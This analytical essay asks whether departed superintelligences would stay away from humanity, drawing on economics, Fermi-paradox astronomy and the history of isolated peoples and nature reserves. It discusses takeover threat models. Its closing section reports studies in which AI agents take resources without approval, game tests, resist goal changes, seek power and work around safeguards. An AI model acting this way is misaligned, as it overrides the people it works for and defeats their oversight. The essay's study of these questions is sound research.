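The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Prefer Law to Values* that people should care more about whether AIs obey the law than about what the AIs value. He compares living with far more capable AIs to choosing a country to retire to. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they mostly need their neighbours to respect their property. He thinks people could live comfortably on their savings if AIs used the same law to keep the peace with humans as they used among themselves.

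In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that AIs could respect one another's property and still take ours. If you saw a farmer take eggs from a hen, you wouldn't conclude that he would steal from you. AIs might also be able to inspect one another's minds for trustworthiness, so they wouldn't have to judge each other by how they treated people. Yudkowsky and Soares add that there might be only one dominant AI, which would have no equals to keep the peace with.

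Hanson's argument is stronger if AIs vary widely in ability. The weaker ones might oppose taking property from humans for fear of being next. But the argument also depends on AIs and people sharing institutions, and separation would weaken that connection. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson recommends that people live intermingled with AIs so that natural alliances include members of both groups.

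Salib and Goldstein (2026) also favour a legal solution, which is to let AIs make contracts, own property and sue. They argue in the *Virginia Law Review* that under present law, humans and AIs will probably be in a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the other side does, each does best by permanently disempowering or destroying it, even though the conflict would be very damaging. Goldstein also recommends these legal rights in a solo paper on war, because they encourage trade, which gives both sides more to lose from fighting. A superintelligence that had stopped trading with people would not have that reason for peace.

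A superintelligence that respected human property might still return to stop humans from building a rival. It could let people keep their farms and houses but forbid anyone to run a large data centre, much as governments forbid private nuclear weapons.

### Limits that others could check

Researchers could test how AI agents respond to a possible rival by putting them in a simulated economy beside a weaker group that could build a competitor, and varying the size of the agents' head start. If the agents only watched the group, or accepted proof that it wasn't building anything dangerous, that would be evidence for a lasting separation. Taking over the group despite having a safe alternative that used few resources would be evidence against one. Researchers could also have the agents promise, before they gained their advantage, to leave the group alone, and then see whether they kept the promise.

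Human behaviour matters just as much. Yudkowsky's answer to the replacement problem is an international treaty that shuts down the development of superintelligence everywhere. If governments agreed to verifiable limits on AI development, and inspectors could reliably find secret projects, a departed superintelligence would have less to fear from people and less reason to police them. The best test would come when a government thought it could gain a decisive advantage by cheating. Limits that held for decades despite such temptations would be good evidence that the separation would last. If secret projects kept escaping detection, or if the computing power needed to build a superintelligence fell so far that inspectors couldn't keep track of it, that would be evidence against a lasting separation.

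## Would all superintelligences have to stay away, and does the silent sky show that any do?

Even if most superintelligences that left Earth had no good reason to return, a single one that did would end the separation. It therefore matters how many there are and whether they can restrain one another.

### Ten agents and a thousand years

If a superintelligence has a 0.1% chance of returning in any given year, the chance that it stays away for 1,000 years is 0.999<sup>1,000</sup>, or about 37%. If ten superintelligences each have the same yearly chance of returning, independently of the others, the chance that all of them stay away for 1,000 years is 0.999<sup>10,000</sup>, or about 1 in 22,000.

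If the ten agents stop 99% of one another's attempts to return, the group's yearly chance of a successful return falls to about 0.01%, and the chance of 1,000 years without one rises to about 90%. Ten agents that police one another could therefore be safer for people than a single unpoliced agent, but they would have to stop 90% of attempts just to be as safe.

If the risk of return stays constant, a superintelligence will almost certainly return eventually, so a separation can last indefinitely only if the risk keeps falling. If one agent's yearly risk starts at 0.1% and halves every century, it has about an 87% chance of never returning. For ten such independent agents, the chance that none ever returns is about 24%.

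### What could divide them

A superintelligence that runs as software can copy itself, so one could become many. After 48 doublings there would be about 280 trillion copies. If one copying in a billion altered the values that kept the original away, and altered copies passed the change on, millions of copies would have altered values. Error-checking could prevent nearly all accidental changes, because a machine can compare a digital copy with the original bit by bit. Deliberate changes are harder to rule out, since copies that do different work will learn different things and may revise their goals.

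Distance would make disagreements harder to settle. A message takes about 45 minutes to cross the asteroid belt, and a question sent to the nearest star would go unanswered for more than eight years. Agents that far apart would have to rely on rules set before they separated. In *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) think such rules could hold even after colonies lose contact, especially if the rules partly enforce themselves.

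Competition could also change which values are common. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) models a wave of colonists spreading between "oases" such as stars. Each colony grows for a while and then launches seeds towards other oases. Nobody can enforce property rights in an empty oasis, so the first seed to arrive gets it. If a colony launches *N* seeds and one in *A* survives the journey, the colony has *N*/*A* successors on average.

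If a colony launches a million seeds and one in every half a million survives, it has two successors on average. A colony that launched earlier, with only 600,000 seeds, would still average more than one, and its descendants would gradually pull ahead of everyone else's. Others could pull ahead of them in the same way, until the average number of successors per colony (*N*/*A*) fell to 1 at the very front. The colonists there would be those who devoted everything they could to speed, whatever the first colonists had wanted.

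Hanson (2003) used similar reasoning in a mailing-list reply to Robert Bradbury, who had proposed that advanced life comes to prefer staying small and invisible. Hanson argued that without unified control over the universe, evolution would favour whoever left the most descendants. In his essay *The Great Filter*, he also argues that colonists who linger too long or choose not to replicate become outnumbered.

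Selection needs many generations to do this, though. Suppose one agent in a thousand is an expansionist, and expansionists double relative to the others every generation. They make up less than 1% of the population after three generations and half of it after ten. *Space races* points out that if probes travel very long distances between stops, there are few generations, so selection might be weak.

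Even if expansionists were the majority, they would not necessarily come back to Earth. In Hanson's model, the front of the colonization wave moves outward, and the few colonists left behind it hurry to catch up. He finds that lone oases like ours could survive in large quiet regions full of unused resources. This is less encouraging for the planet where the wave starts than for planets it passes over. The model also suggests that colonists with these preferences would not leave the solar system until economic growth there had slowed, and by then they might have used up Earth.

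### Moravec's wildlife

The roboticist Hans Moravec expected machines to leave Earth and later absorb it. In *Robot* (1999), he predicted that machines would match human intelligence by 2040 and surpass it by 2050, and he regarded them as humanity's evolutionary heirs.

In an earlier essay, *The Age of Robots*, Moravec describes a separation that people impose by law. Robot companies do the work on Earth, and taxes on them support everyone. Designers build the law into the companies' motives, including "police" clauses that make them act together against any company that goes rogue. People may improve their bodies within limits. Anyone who wants to go further must give up the vote, the subsidised income and the right to live on Earth, in return for enough money to set up a home in space. Blair reports in *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec* that Moravec calls these emigrants "Exes"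 and imagines some of them as giant robotic bushes with trillions of atomic-sized fingers.

Moravec did not expect the arrangement to stay orderly. In an extract from a 1995 interview, reproduced by Elon University, he imagines a company going out of business and leaving its research division unsupervised in space. The division becomes "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife" and turns all the local materials into machines. According to a summary of Platt's *Superhumanism* (1995), Moravec thought the civilisation in space would eventually subsume Earth, and considered this inevitable and desirable.

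Moravec forecasts this scenario without a worked model, but it shows a real weakness in separation by law. The police clauses bind companies that still depend on human customers, while the wildlife has no customers and can grow throughout the solar system. Moravec suggests extending the clauses to planetary defence, but the defenders would have to keep pace with an opponent that could eventually have billions of times as much energy as Earth receives.

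### What could hold them together

Nick Bostrom uses the word "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. With a singleton among the departed superintelligences, there would be one decision about returning instead of ten, but nobody could stop the singleton if it decided to return. Naudé (2022) describes a similar risk in *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, where one AI that dominates the planet might destroy civilisation deliberately or by accident.

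Wu argues in a student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022), that a singleton is far from certain because turning a breakthrough into power takes time. Chemists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, but the first atomic bomb exploded only in July 1945, and having the bomb did not give the United States control of the world. Rivals also need only enough strength to resist, which usually takes less time to acquire than the strength to dominate.

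Wu thinks several competing AIs would be safer for people than one, partly because some might stop a rival from gaining power by exterminating humanity. This could work while Earth's resources were large enough to affect the balance of power, but during that time the same competition would give each AI a reason to take Earth first. Once each AI had a million times Earth's resources, it would have little reason to care if a rival took Earth.

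Fear could also keep superintelligences quiet, even if no ruler forced them to be. In a "dark forest" universe, an idea from Liu Cixin's science fiction, every civilisation hides because any that reveals itself risks destruction. Naudé suggests that economists study the choices this would create, such as whether to contact another civilisation and how to deter it from striking. A superintelligence with this fear might avoid building a Dyson swarm because the swarm's heat would be visible from far away. Earth would then keep its sunlight. But people broadcast radio signals, and a superintelligence hiding nearby might come back to silence them.

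### Turning inward and waiting

If superintelligences tend to withdraw, some built by other civilisations may have done so long ago. This might help answer the question the physicist Enrico Fermi asked about aliens in 1950, "Where is everybody?" The question is difficult because colonising a galaxy should take much less time than galaxies have existed. One answer is the zoo hypothesis, which says that aliens deliberately leave Earth alone. Two other answers are closer to the idea of withdrawal.

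John Smart's transcension hypothesis proposes that advanced civilisations move inward, towards dense and efficient computation, instead of spreading outward. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) objects that a civilisation could do both, keeping most of its activity in one efficient place while using a small share of its resources to send probes and archives to nearby stars as a precaution. This is a good objection, because an agent that prefers to live in a small space might still act far outside it to protect it.

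Sandberg and colleagues propose the aestivation hypothesis, named after the sleep in which some animals pass a hot summer. They suggest that early civilisations expanded, gathered resources and are now waiting for the universe to cool. The physical argument starts from Landauer's principle, which says that erasing one bit of information requires at least

*E* = *kT* ln 2

of energy, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature of the surroundings that absorb the heat. Computers can avoid most erasures but not all, because they have to correct errors.

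The background radiation is now at about 3 K. As the universe expands, it should cool to a floor of about 2.7 × 10<sup>−30</sup> K in about 1.4 trillion years. A joule would then be enough to erase about 10<sup>30</sup> times as many bits as it can today. Sandberg and colleagues think a more realistic system might start work at 10<sup>−8</sup> K, in about 270 billion years. It could still erase about 300 million times as many bits per joule as it could today.

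The civilisation would sleep until long after the Sun has died, but it might still interfere with others while it waits. It expands before it sleeps, and it would not want anyone to waste its resources in the meantime. Sandberg and colleagues expect it to leave machines on guard, which might ban younger civilisations from launching self-replicating probes. Earth would be worth guarding too, since by their calculation its mass, turned into energy in the coldest era, could power more computation than burning the whole observable universe would today.

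Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) reply in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* that there is no need to wait. Erasing a bit means moving entropy, or disorder, out of the computer's memory. Sandberg and colleagues implicitly assume that this entropy must go into the background radiation, but anything that has not reached equilibrium can absorb some of it.

Take two blocks of metal at 400 K and 100 K, each of which needs 1,000 joules to warm by one kelvin. An engine running on the heat that flows between them can power the erasing machine, which puts the memory's entropy into the colder block. This can continue until both blocks are at 250 K. The blocks can absorb

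1,000 × ln(250<sup>2</sup> / (400 × 100)) ≈ 446 joules per kelvin

of entropy, enough to erase about 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> bits. The temperature of space does not appear in the calculation, so waiting for it to fall would gain nothing.

Bennett and colleagues conclude that a civilisation has a reason to wait only after it has taken control of all the matter it can reach and used up every such imbalance. Until then, the cooling of the universe gives it an extra reason to take control of more matter. They caution that both sides rely on a simplified picture of the background radiation, but their reply seems right. It reverses what the hypothesis implies for people, because an agent that wanted as much computation as possible would be collecting matter, including Earth's.

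### Every civilisation, without exception

The standard objection to theories like these is that they must apply to everyone. Sandberg and colleagues accept that one unusual civilisation, or one group within it, would break the explanation. If 10,000 civilisations each had an independent 99.9% chance of staying quiet, the chance that all of them did would be about 1 in 22,000. The chance would be the same for ten superintelligences over 1,000 years if each had an independent 99.9% chance of staying quiet each year.

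They answer that one old civilisation might enforce its rules over such a large region that the rules look universal to anyone inside it. A single decision, rather than 10,000 separate ones, would then explain the silence. But Earth would lie within that civilisation's territory, under a limit that people had not yet reached, so this would be a poor example of political separation.

### Searching for waste heat

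A Dyson swarm (astronomers usually call it a Dyson sphere) must get rid of the energy it collects. At around room temperature it would glow mostly in infrared, so astronomers can search for stars and galaxies that give off more infrared than expected.

Griffith, Wright and colleagues (2015), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III*, searched about 100,000 galaxies in images from WISE, a space telescope that surveyed the whole sky in infrared. They found none in which a civilisation could be turning more than 85% of the starlight into heat. Only 50 were bright enough in infrared for the share to be above 50%, and dust around young stars can produce the same glow. The result is good evidence against civilisations that use nearly all of a galaxy's light, but the search could easily have missed a galaxy where one star in ten had a complete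 swarm of energy collectors around it.

Project Hephaistos, based at Uppsala University in Sweden, looks for swarms around individual stars in our own galaxy. A first study of more than 100 million stars found that, in the most favourable case, at most about 1 in 100,000 could have a swarm. Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024), in *Project Hephaistos*, then examined about five million stars within roughly 1,000 light years. WISE had detected about 320,000 of these at both of the wavelengths where a swarm would be most obvious. The team compared the light from those 320,000 with 220,745 models of a star whose swarm captured at least 10% of its output, and about 11,000 matched. The team then removed stars in dusty nebulae, weak signals and other false alarms, which left seven candidates, all small, dim stars called red dwarfs.

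The case for the candidates has weakened. Three of the seven, labelled A, B and G, have radio sources near them in the sky, which is unusual for red dwarfs. Ren, Garrett and Siemion (2025), in *High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos*, took sharper images of the source near G and traced it to a distant galaxy with an active black hole. WISE's images are so blurred that a dusty galaxy behind a star can look like part of the star.

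In *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026) measured whether the infrared light from the other six candidates and three newer ones came from exactly where each star was. They found strong signs of a background galaxy for B and C and suggestive signs for A. The evidence for E, F, H and J was ambiguous, and D and I showed no clear contamination.

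In July 2026, Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues, in *Project Hephaistos*, used the James Webb Space Telescope to settle two more cases, candidates D and E. Each has a galaxy about one arcsecond away in the sky, and that galaxy produces the extra infrared. A swarm at the temperature the earlier study inferred would have been within about 0.01 arcseconds of its star, far too close to appear as a separate object. Candidate D had passed Ren and colleagues' tests better than any other, and its extra infrared still came from a galaxy, so the lack of an obvious galaxy near candidate I is only weak evidence that it has a swarm.

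Zackrisson and colleagues also explain why the 2024 study underestimated this problem. It put the chance of a suitable galaxy lying behind any given star at about 12 in a million, and applied that to the roughly 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at the longer wavelengths. This gives two or three false alarms. But WISE may have detected some of those stars only because a galaxy behind them made them look brighter. Applied to all five million stars, the same chance gives about 60. (That is too many, since other checks would have removed most of them.)

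A separate search in 2024 reported 54 candidates, according to *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025). Such lists help astronomers choose which stars to examine more closely, but nobody has confirmed a Dyson swarm.

### Why silence is weak evidence

These searches could not detect a superintelligence that captured little of its star's light. The lowest share that Suazo and colleagues' models covered was 10%. Around a star like the Sun, an industry that started at 1 terawatt would need about 45 doublings to capture that much. If it stopped growing before then, the searches would miss it, whether the superintelligence running it had withdrawn peacefully or killed its makers.

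An empty universe would look just as quiet as one where others had withdrawn. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 60% chance that nobody else exists, a 10% chance that others exist but have withdrawn quietly, and a 30% chance that others have expanded visibly. Suppose also that there is only a 5% chance we would have missed visible expansion.

| | Before searching | Chance of seeing nothing | After seeing nothing |
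|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else | 60% | 100% | 84% |
| Quiet withdrawal | 10% | 100% | 14% |
| Visible expansion | 30% | 5% | 2% |

Quiet withdrawal has become more likely only because visible expansion has become less likely. An empty universe is six times as likely as quiet withdrawal, just as it was before the search.

People would also be unlikely to exist near a civilisation that took everything, because it would probably have used Earth before humans evolved. The quiet around our own star is therefore a biased sample. Distant galaxies are a less biased one, though astronomers see them as they were millions or billions of years ago.

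Astronomers who found a civilisation that had withdrawn would still need to know what happened to its home planet. A partial swarm that left a living planet in full sunlight would be excellent evidence that separation can last, while a swarm that blocked the planet's sunlight would be evidence against it.

Researchers can study how the number of AIs affects separation without astronomical evidence. They could put many copies of an AI agent in a simulated economy beside a weaker group, let the copies learn separately, and record how often any of them took the group's resources. They could then vary the number of copies and how quickly they could communicate. It would be evidence for a lasting separation if the other copies reliably stopped one that tried to take resources, even when they gained nothing by it, and evidence against one if the first theft led the others to race for what was left.

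## How have isolated peoples and nature reserves fared beside stronger neighbours?

Astronomers have found no example of a powerful civilisation leaving a weaker one alone, so the nearest evidence is how people have treated weaker neighbours on Earth. Both sides of the debate use it. *Economic Topology, ASI, and the Separation Equilibrium* lists uncontacted tribes, Australia and the Galapagos among its examples of "islands", and mkualquiera adds in the comments that a superintelligence might look after humanity much as people keep wildlife reserves. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that hardly anyone wants chimpanzees to die out, but people still destroy their habitat to get land and wood.

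A superintelligence that had left Earth could come back whenever it liked, so the useful cases are those where the stronger side can already get in. Australia and the Galapagos are poor examples because their wildlife evolved in isolation when very little could cross the sea, not because a stronger neighbour chose to stay away. Once ships could reach Australia, settlers brought cats and foxes, which helped wipe out many of its native mammals.

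### Peoples who avoid contact

Survival International's *Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples* (2025) counts at least 196 peoples and groups in ten countries who avoid contact with outsiders, about 95% of them in the Amazon. Survival International campaigns for these peoples, so it has an interest in showing that they are numerous and in danger. *Remote sensing evidence for population growth of isolated indigenous societies in Amazonia* (Walker, Flinn and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate of only 30 to 50 isolated societies in the region. The estimates differ partly because Brazil's official list, which Survival International follows, has eight separate groups of uncontacted Yanomami, while Walker and colleagues recognise one.

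These peoples know about the outside world, and most have metal tools that they traded for, took or found. Outsiders come mainly for resources. Survival International reports that resource extraction and other business activities threaten 96% of the groups. Logging threatens nearly 65% and mining more than 40%, while missionaries are trying to reach more than one group in six. The organisation warns that almost half of the groups could be wiped out within ten years.

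That warning is a campaign group's judgement, but satellite images also suggest that most of the small groups are in trouble. Walker, Kesler and Hill (2016), in *Are Isolated Indigenous Populations Headed toward Extinction?*, tracked the gardens and villages of eight groups for 10 to 14 years. Only one population, in the Brazilian state of Acre, was both large and growing. The 2023 study again found a growing population in Acre, where 500 to 1,000 people were clearing about 17% more land each year. Better access to steel tools may explain some of that increase.

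### What follows contact

Disease has killed large numbers of isolated people after contact with outsiders. *Mortality from contact-related epidemics among indigenous populations in Greater Amazonia* (Walker, Sattenspiel and Hill, 2015) compiles records of 117 epidemics between 1875 and 2008, mostly of measles, influenza and malaria. On average, an epidemic killed 25% of the population within a year, and the worst killed 97%. Another epidemic typically followed about seven years later. Six epidemics that each killed a quarter of the people would leave about 18% of them, ignoring births. This is consistent with Survival International's figure that three quarters of the Brazilian Amazon peoples who survived contact lost more than 80% of their population.

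Researchers and campaigners disagree about whether contact has to be so deadly. Death rates have fallen, and the 2015 study predicts about 10% mortality for a contact made that year. Hill, who was present soon after several first contacts, reports that constant medical care and extra food can reduce deaths to almost none. One band of 25 Ache people in Paraguay lost one person after contact in 1978. But dozens of Yora people in Peru died within weeks when missionaries who had cared for them for up to six months went on leave. Survival International cites the Brazilian official Sydney Possuelo, who organised doctors, nurses and a helicopter for a contact with the Arara in 1981 and still saw people die. The successes, which involved only a few dozen people each, show that safe contact is possible, but it seems to require sustained care that outsiders often fail to provide.

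A superintelligence wouldn't carry measles. It could still do great harm by offering help that people came to depend on and then losing interest.

The weaker side may also want contact. Walker, Kesler and Hill say that people they interviewed after contact agreed they had stayed isolated mostly because they feared extermination and slavery. They also say that isolated people want to trade, especially for machetes and axes. Survival International argues that wanting a machete is different from wanting a lasting relationship. But wanting tools has still given isolated people a reason to approach their neighbours, and humans might similarly seek out a departed superintelligence for its medicines.

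### North Sentinel and Great Nicobar

The best-known case of lasting isolation is North Sentinel Island, which is about the size of Manhattan and lies in India's Andaman and Nicobar archipelago. According to Survival International, outsiders have been trying to make contact for at least 140 years, and the Sentinelese have warned them off or attacked them. Indian officials visited intermittently with coconuts and other gifts from the 1960s to the late 1990s. In 2018 the islanders killed an American missionary, and in 2025 the authorities arrested a would-be social media influencer who had landed briefly.

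Neighbouring peoples fared much worse. The Great Andamanese numbered almost 7,000 when the British colonised the islands in the 1850s, and about 50 survive today. The Onge lost 85% of their population, and the Jangil died out.

Survival International credits the islanders' resistance with keeping outsiders away. It probably did deter missionaries and fishermen, but bows and arrows could not stop the Indian navy, so India's restraint must be part of the explanation. India can easily show restraint because it already controls the surrounding sea and nobody has found much they want on the island.

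Great Nicobar, in the same archipelago, has the same government. Most of the Shompen people in its forest also refuse contact, and some have thrown spears at official visitors. But their land is worth far more to the state because the island lies near the busy shipping route through the Strait of Malacca. India plans to build a huge port there and bring in 650,000 settlers.

### Chimpanzees

Yudkowsky and Soares are right that chimpanzees are in decline. *Concerted conservation actions to support chimpanzee cultures* (Wessling, Whiten and colleagues, 2025) puts the population at fewer than 460,000, down from 1 to 2 million historically. *Human-Borne Pathogens* gives a lower estimate of 172,000 to 300,000.

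Habitat loss explains only part of the decline in western chimpanzees. *Illegal Hunting and Chimpanzee Distribution in the Seringbara Region* reports that their number fell by 80% between 1990 and 2014, while their range shrank by only 20%. Most of the missing animals therefore disappeared from areas where others still live. The forest in those areas may have got worse, but Wessling and colleagues also list disease, poaching and the pet trade among the main threats.

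Miners are a better model for a superintelligence that has no use for people than poachers and pet traders, who want the chimpanzees themselves. Mining companies mostly want what is under the forest, yet *Threat of mining to African great apes* (2024) finds that up to a third of Africa's great apes face risks from mining.

### How long reserves last

If a superintelligence treated Earth as a nature reserve, people would need the reserve to last. *The uncertain future of protected lands and waters* (Golden Kroner, Qin and colleagues, 2019) counted 3,749 cases in 73 countries between 1892 and 2018 in which governments weakened the rules of a protected area, shrank the area or abolished it. Governments removed protection from about 520,000 square kilometres and weakened it across another 1.66 million. Where the cause was known, 62% of the cases involved industrial-scale extraction or development.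 PADDDtracker, an online database, now lists more than 4,400 cases up to 2020, with 61% linked to industry.

Some of the changes were harmless. Of the 269 events in the United States, 186 came from a single rule that let Native American tribes gather plants. Governments later reversed about a quarter of all the events. But the count leaves out countries whose legal records are hard to obtain, and reserves that are protected in law but not in practice. The University of Kent's *The hidden abandonment crisis affecting global conservation* describes projects that have quietly stopped but still count towards official targets. In the UK, 28% of the land has some protection, but one assessment found that less than 6% is effectively managed for nature.

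The longer a reserve holds something valuable, the more likely it is to lose protection at some point. In 2017 the US Congress approved oil and gas development in the Arctic National Wildlife Refuge, after 114 unsuccessful proposals over 30 years. Even if each proposal has only a small chance of approval, the chance that at least one passes grows with the number of attempts.

A government's protection can also weaken. *Brazilian Amazon indigenous territories under deforestation pressure* finds that average deforestation inside these territories nearly tripled, from 0.50 square kilometres a year in 2013–2018 to 1.45 in 2019–2021, and links the rise to weaker environmental policy. *Investigating the Yanomami malaria outbreak puzzle* connects a surge of illegal mining to changes of government, especially the election of Jair Bolsonaro, who openly opposed protecting indigenous land.

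Even so, protection helps wildlife a lot. *Role of protected areas in mitigating range loss and local extinctions* compares the ranges of 483 land mammals in the 1970s with their recent ranges. Species disappeared half as often from continuously protected areas as from similar unprotected ones. But humanity has only one planet, and halving the risk of losing it would still leave a serious danger.

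### Japan's closure

In the 1630s Japan's military government, the Tokugawa shogunate, chose separation. It forbade Japanese people to travel abroad, on pain of death, and in 1639 expelled the Portuguese, whose missionaries it saw as a threat. When envoys came from Portuguese Macau in 1640 to ask for trade to resume, the shogunate executed 61 members of the party.

Japan's closure was never complete. Chinese and Dutch merchants traded at Nagasaki, and the Dutch regularly reported foreign news to the shogunate. Japan also dealt with Korea, the Ryukyu Islands and the Ainu people to the north. But it kept nearly all Europeans out for more than two centuries.

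In July 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy arrived with four warships, two of them steamers, and demanded that Japan open its ports. He returned with a larger squadron in 1854, and the shogunate signed a treaty opening two ports. The United States wanted trade, help for shipwrecked sailors, and coal for steamships crossing the Pacific to China.

In 1640 no European state could have sent enough troops to defeat Japan, but by 1853 Japan was the weaker party. Steam power gave Americans a new reason to come, since their ships needed coal, and made it much easier for them to force their way in. It therefore raised *G* and lowered *C* in the test for staying away, *G* < *C* + *V*.

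### Why some cases lasted

North Sentinel has little that outsiders want, and landing there is dangerous. India also has reasons to keep people away, including the harm contact did to the neighbouring tribes. A protector's reasons can be more selfish. *Great Apes and Biodiversity Offset Projects in Africa* notes that ape tourism brings income to local people, and that Rwanda's Volcanoes National Park provides much of the country's water. Such benefits might give a state a motive to keep a forest even if it cared nothing for the animals.

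When separation failed, the land had usually become more valuable, entry had become easier, or the protector had changed its mind. In Indonesia, for example, about 500 uncontacted Hongana Manyawa people live in a forest where companies are mining nickel, a metal used in electric-car batteries. Their land would have been much less attractive to miners a few decades ago.

None of these cases comes close to being a valuable, easily entered territory that its neighbour left alone for centuries without gaining anything by doing so. Such a case would be a stronger precedent for lasting separation. North Sentinel might become one if prospectors found oil there and India left it in the ground. Great Nicobar will provide a test sooner. If India gave up its planned port there for the sake of the Shompen, that would be evidence that a powerful party can make a substantial sacrifice to leave a weaker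 one alone, while building the port would be evidence against this.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A superintelligence may not need the pasture, timber or converts that drew people into forests, and it could get its metal from asteroids. Plentiful resources elsewhere wouldn't by themselves protect Earth, but they could ease the kind of pressure that pushes miners into reserves. *Global mining has undermined forest conservation within and beyond protected areas* (Ren, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that about 11% of the forest lost to mining between 2001 and 2020 was inside protected areas, rising to about 19% in the last five years of that period.

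In another respect, the comparison is too optimistic, because humans might build a rival superintelligence, whereas the Sentinelese cannot build anything that threatens India. These cases therefore leave out one of the strongest reasons for a superintelligence to return, and the commitment problems that reason would create.

States also contain many people with different aims. Much of the mining and logging in the Amazon is illegal, and even a government that wants to stop it may fail. A single superintelligence might have no poachers to control and no elections to change its policy, but one of its decisions could affect every person on Earth. Similarly, one legal action can change several protected areas at once, and Golden Kroner and colleagues found that such actions accounted for 89% of the events they counted.

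Finally, a superintelligence might keep the same goals indefinitely. If those goals included some concern for humans, this would protect people from the kind of political change that harmed the Yanomami. Fixed goals could also prevent improvement. Brazil sent expeditions to contact isolated peoples until officials saw how many died and adopted a no-contact policy. A superintelligence with fixed goals could learn that its actions were killing people, but it would have reason to stop only if it already cared about them.

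## What does the behaviour of present AI systems show?

Present AI systems resemble a superintelligence more closely than governments and mining companies do, and researchers can put the same system in the same situation hundreds of times. Left to themselves, these systems might turn inward, seek people out or try to acquire more resources. Turning inward would fit a lasting separation best, and trying to acquire resources would fit it worst. Their behaviour might also show whether their goals can be fully satisfied.

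Present systems run on hardware that people can switch off, so misbehaviour is risky for them. Their restraint may therefore reflect a high *C* rather than a positive *V* in the test for staying away, *G* < *C* + *V*.

### Models with nothing to do

In May 2025 the AI company Anthropic described an experiment with its model Claude Opus 4. Researchers connected two copies of the model, gave them a prompt such as "You have complete freedom", and let them talk. In 90 to 100% of the conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness or their own existence. Across 200 conversations of 30 turns each, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per conversation. By the end, most conversations had moved on to cosmic unity, and they often included Sanskrit, emoji or blank messages. Anthropic calls this a "spiritual bliss" attractor and reports that it did not intentionally train the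 model to behave this way.

This looks like turning inward, but copies that could end the conversation did so after about seven turns, usually before reaching the blissful stage. Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* compares the pattern to a game in which an AI repeatedly redraws an image until it becomes a caricature. If the comparison is right, a slight leaning might be enough to explain the bliss. A leaning that grew by 10% with each turn would be about 17 times as strong after 30 turns.

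The pattern also disappeared in later models. In April 2026 Anthropic reported on 200 such conversations for each of several models. Claude Opus 4.1 reached the blissful state in 32% of them, but no model from the 4.5 generation onward did. Claude Mythos Preview mostly discussed its uncertainty about its own experiences, and 55% of its conversations ended with the copies repeatedly discussing their inability to stop. Some pairs of models invented a small task at the start but dropped it within a few turns. A tendency that disappears between one generation of models and the next is weak evidence about what a superintelligence would do.

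In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) gave single agents a memory and a way to message a human operator, but no task. He ran six models from four companies three times each, for ten cycles per run. In seven of the 18 runs, the agents set themselves projects. One designed an algorithm inspired by ants' scent trails and found bugs in it, although it had no way to run the code. In four runs, the agents experimented on their own thinking, and in the other seven they philosophised about their own nature. All six runs of OpenAI's two models produced projects, while all three runs of Claude Opus 4.1 produced philosophy.

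Claude Sonnet 4 sent the operator an average of 8.3 messages per run, while OpenAI's o3 sent 0.7. No agent asked for more capabilities or tried to keep running after its session ended. This is mildly encouraging, but there was almost nothing for them to take. The prompt also described them as "designed for continuous exploration", which is close to giving them a task.

Anthropic found a stronger sign that an AI wants to deal with people when it let Claude Opus 4 choose between tasks or do nothing. The model preferred 90% of the tasks with positive or ambiguous effects to doing nothing, and preferred doing nothing to 87% of the harmful ones. This probably reflects its training as a helpful assistant. A superintelligence that kept such a preference might not want to leave people, or might come back to help them.

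### Taking more than a task needs

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested whether agents would break rules to get something useful. Ten models were given seven workplace computing tasks. In one, a cloud service is about to run short of money, and the agent can request an extension or take credits from another team without the required approval. Each task had eight versions, and each model attempted every version three times. The agents broke the rules in 86 of 1,680 runs, or about 5%. Two Gemini models accounted for two thirds of these cases, breaking the rules in about 17% of their runs, compared with about 2% for the other eight models.

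Telling the agents that success was critical made little difference. Blocking the legitimate route made them 15.7 percentage points more likely to take what they shouldn't, though they still held back in most of those runs. This gives some support to the argument that plentiful resources elsewhere would protect Earth, since the agents were more restrained when they had another way to succeed. It also suggests that the protection would weaken if those resources ran out.

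In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) looked for a wider range of behaviour, including hoarding resources, gaining unnecessary privileges and hiding what the agent had done. Seven models managed an isolated computer system through 2,800 tasks in total. Some instructions included a threat to terminate any agent that passed fewer than 70% of its tests, and some included a warning that reviewers would look for shortcuts. AI judges examined the results, and the researchers used human ratings to correct for the judges' errors.

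The corrected rate of power-seeking was between 0 and about 5%, depending on the model. When Azarm and colleagues explicitly told agents to seek power, the judges detected it every time, so the low rates don't seem to result from judges that miss all power-seeking, though they might still miss subtler cases. The researchers also found that gaming the tests and resisting changes to goals were more pronounced than power-seeking.

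Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, gives some evidence about the model's motives. While monitoring its staff's use of the model, Anthropic found that the model worked around safeguards in fewer than 0.01% of responses, always to complete a user's task. In tests, the model was slightly more willing than Claude Opus 5 to bypass a required approval, but slightly less likely to explore the limits of its access for no reason. Anthropic takes this as weak evidence that the model is overeager to finish tasks and doesn't seek control unconditionally.

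An overeager AI might leave people alone once it had finished its task, which would make a lasting separation more likely. But a superintelligence could have a task with no end, and then its eagerness would have much the same effect as a desire for power.

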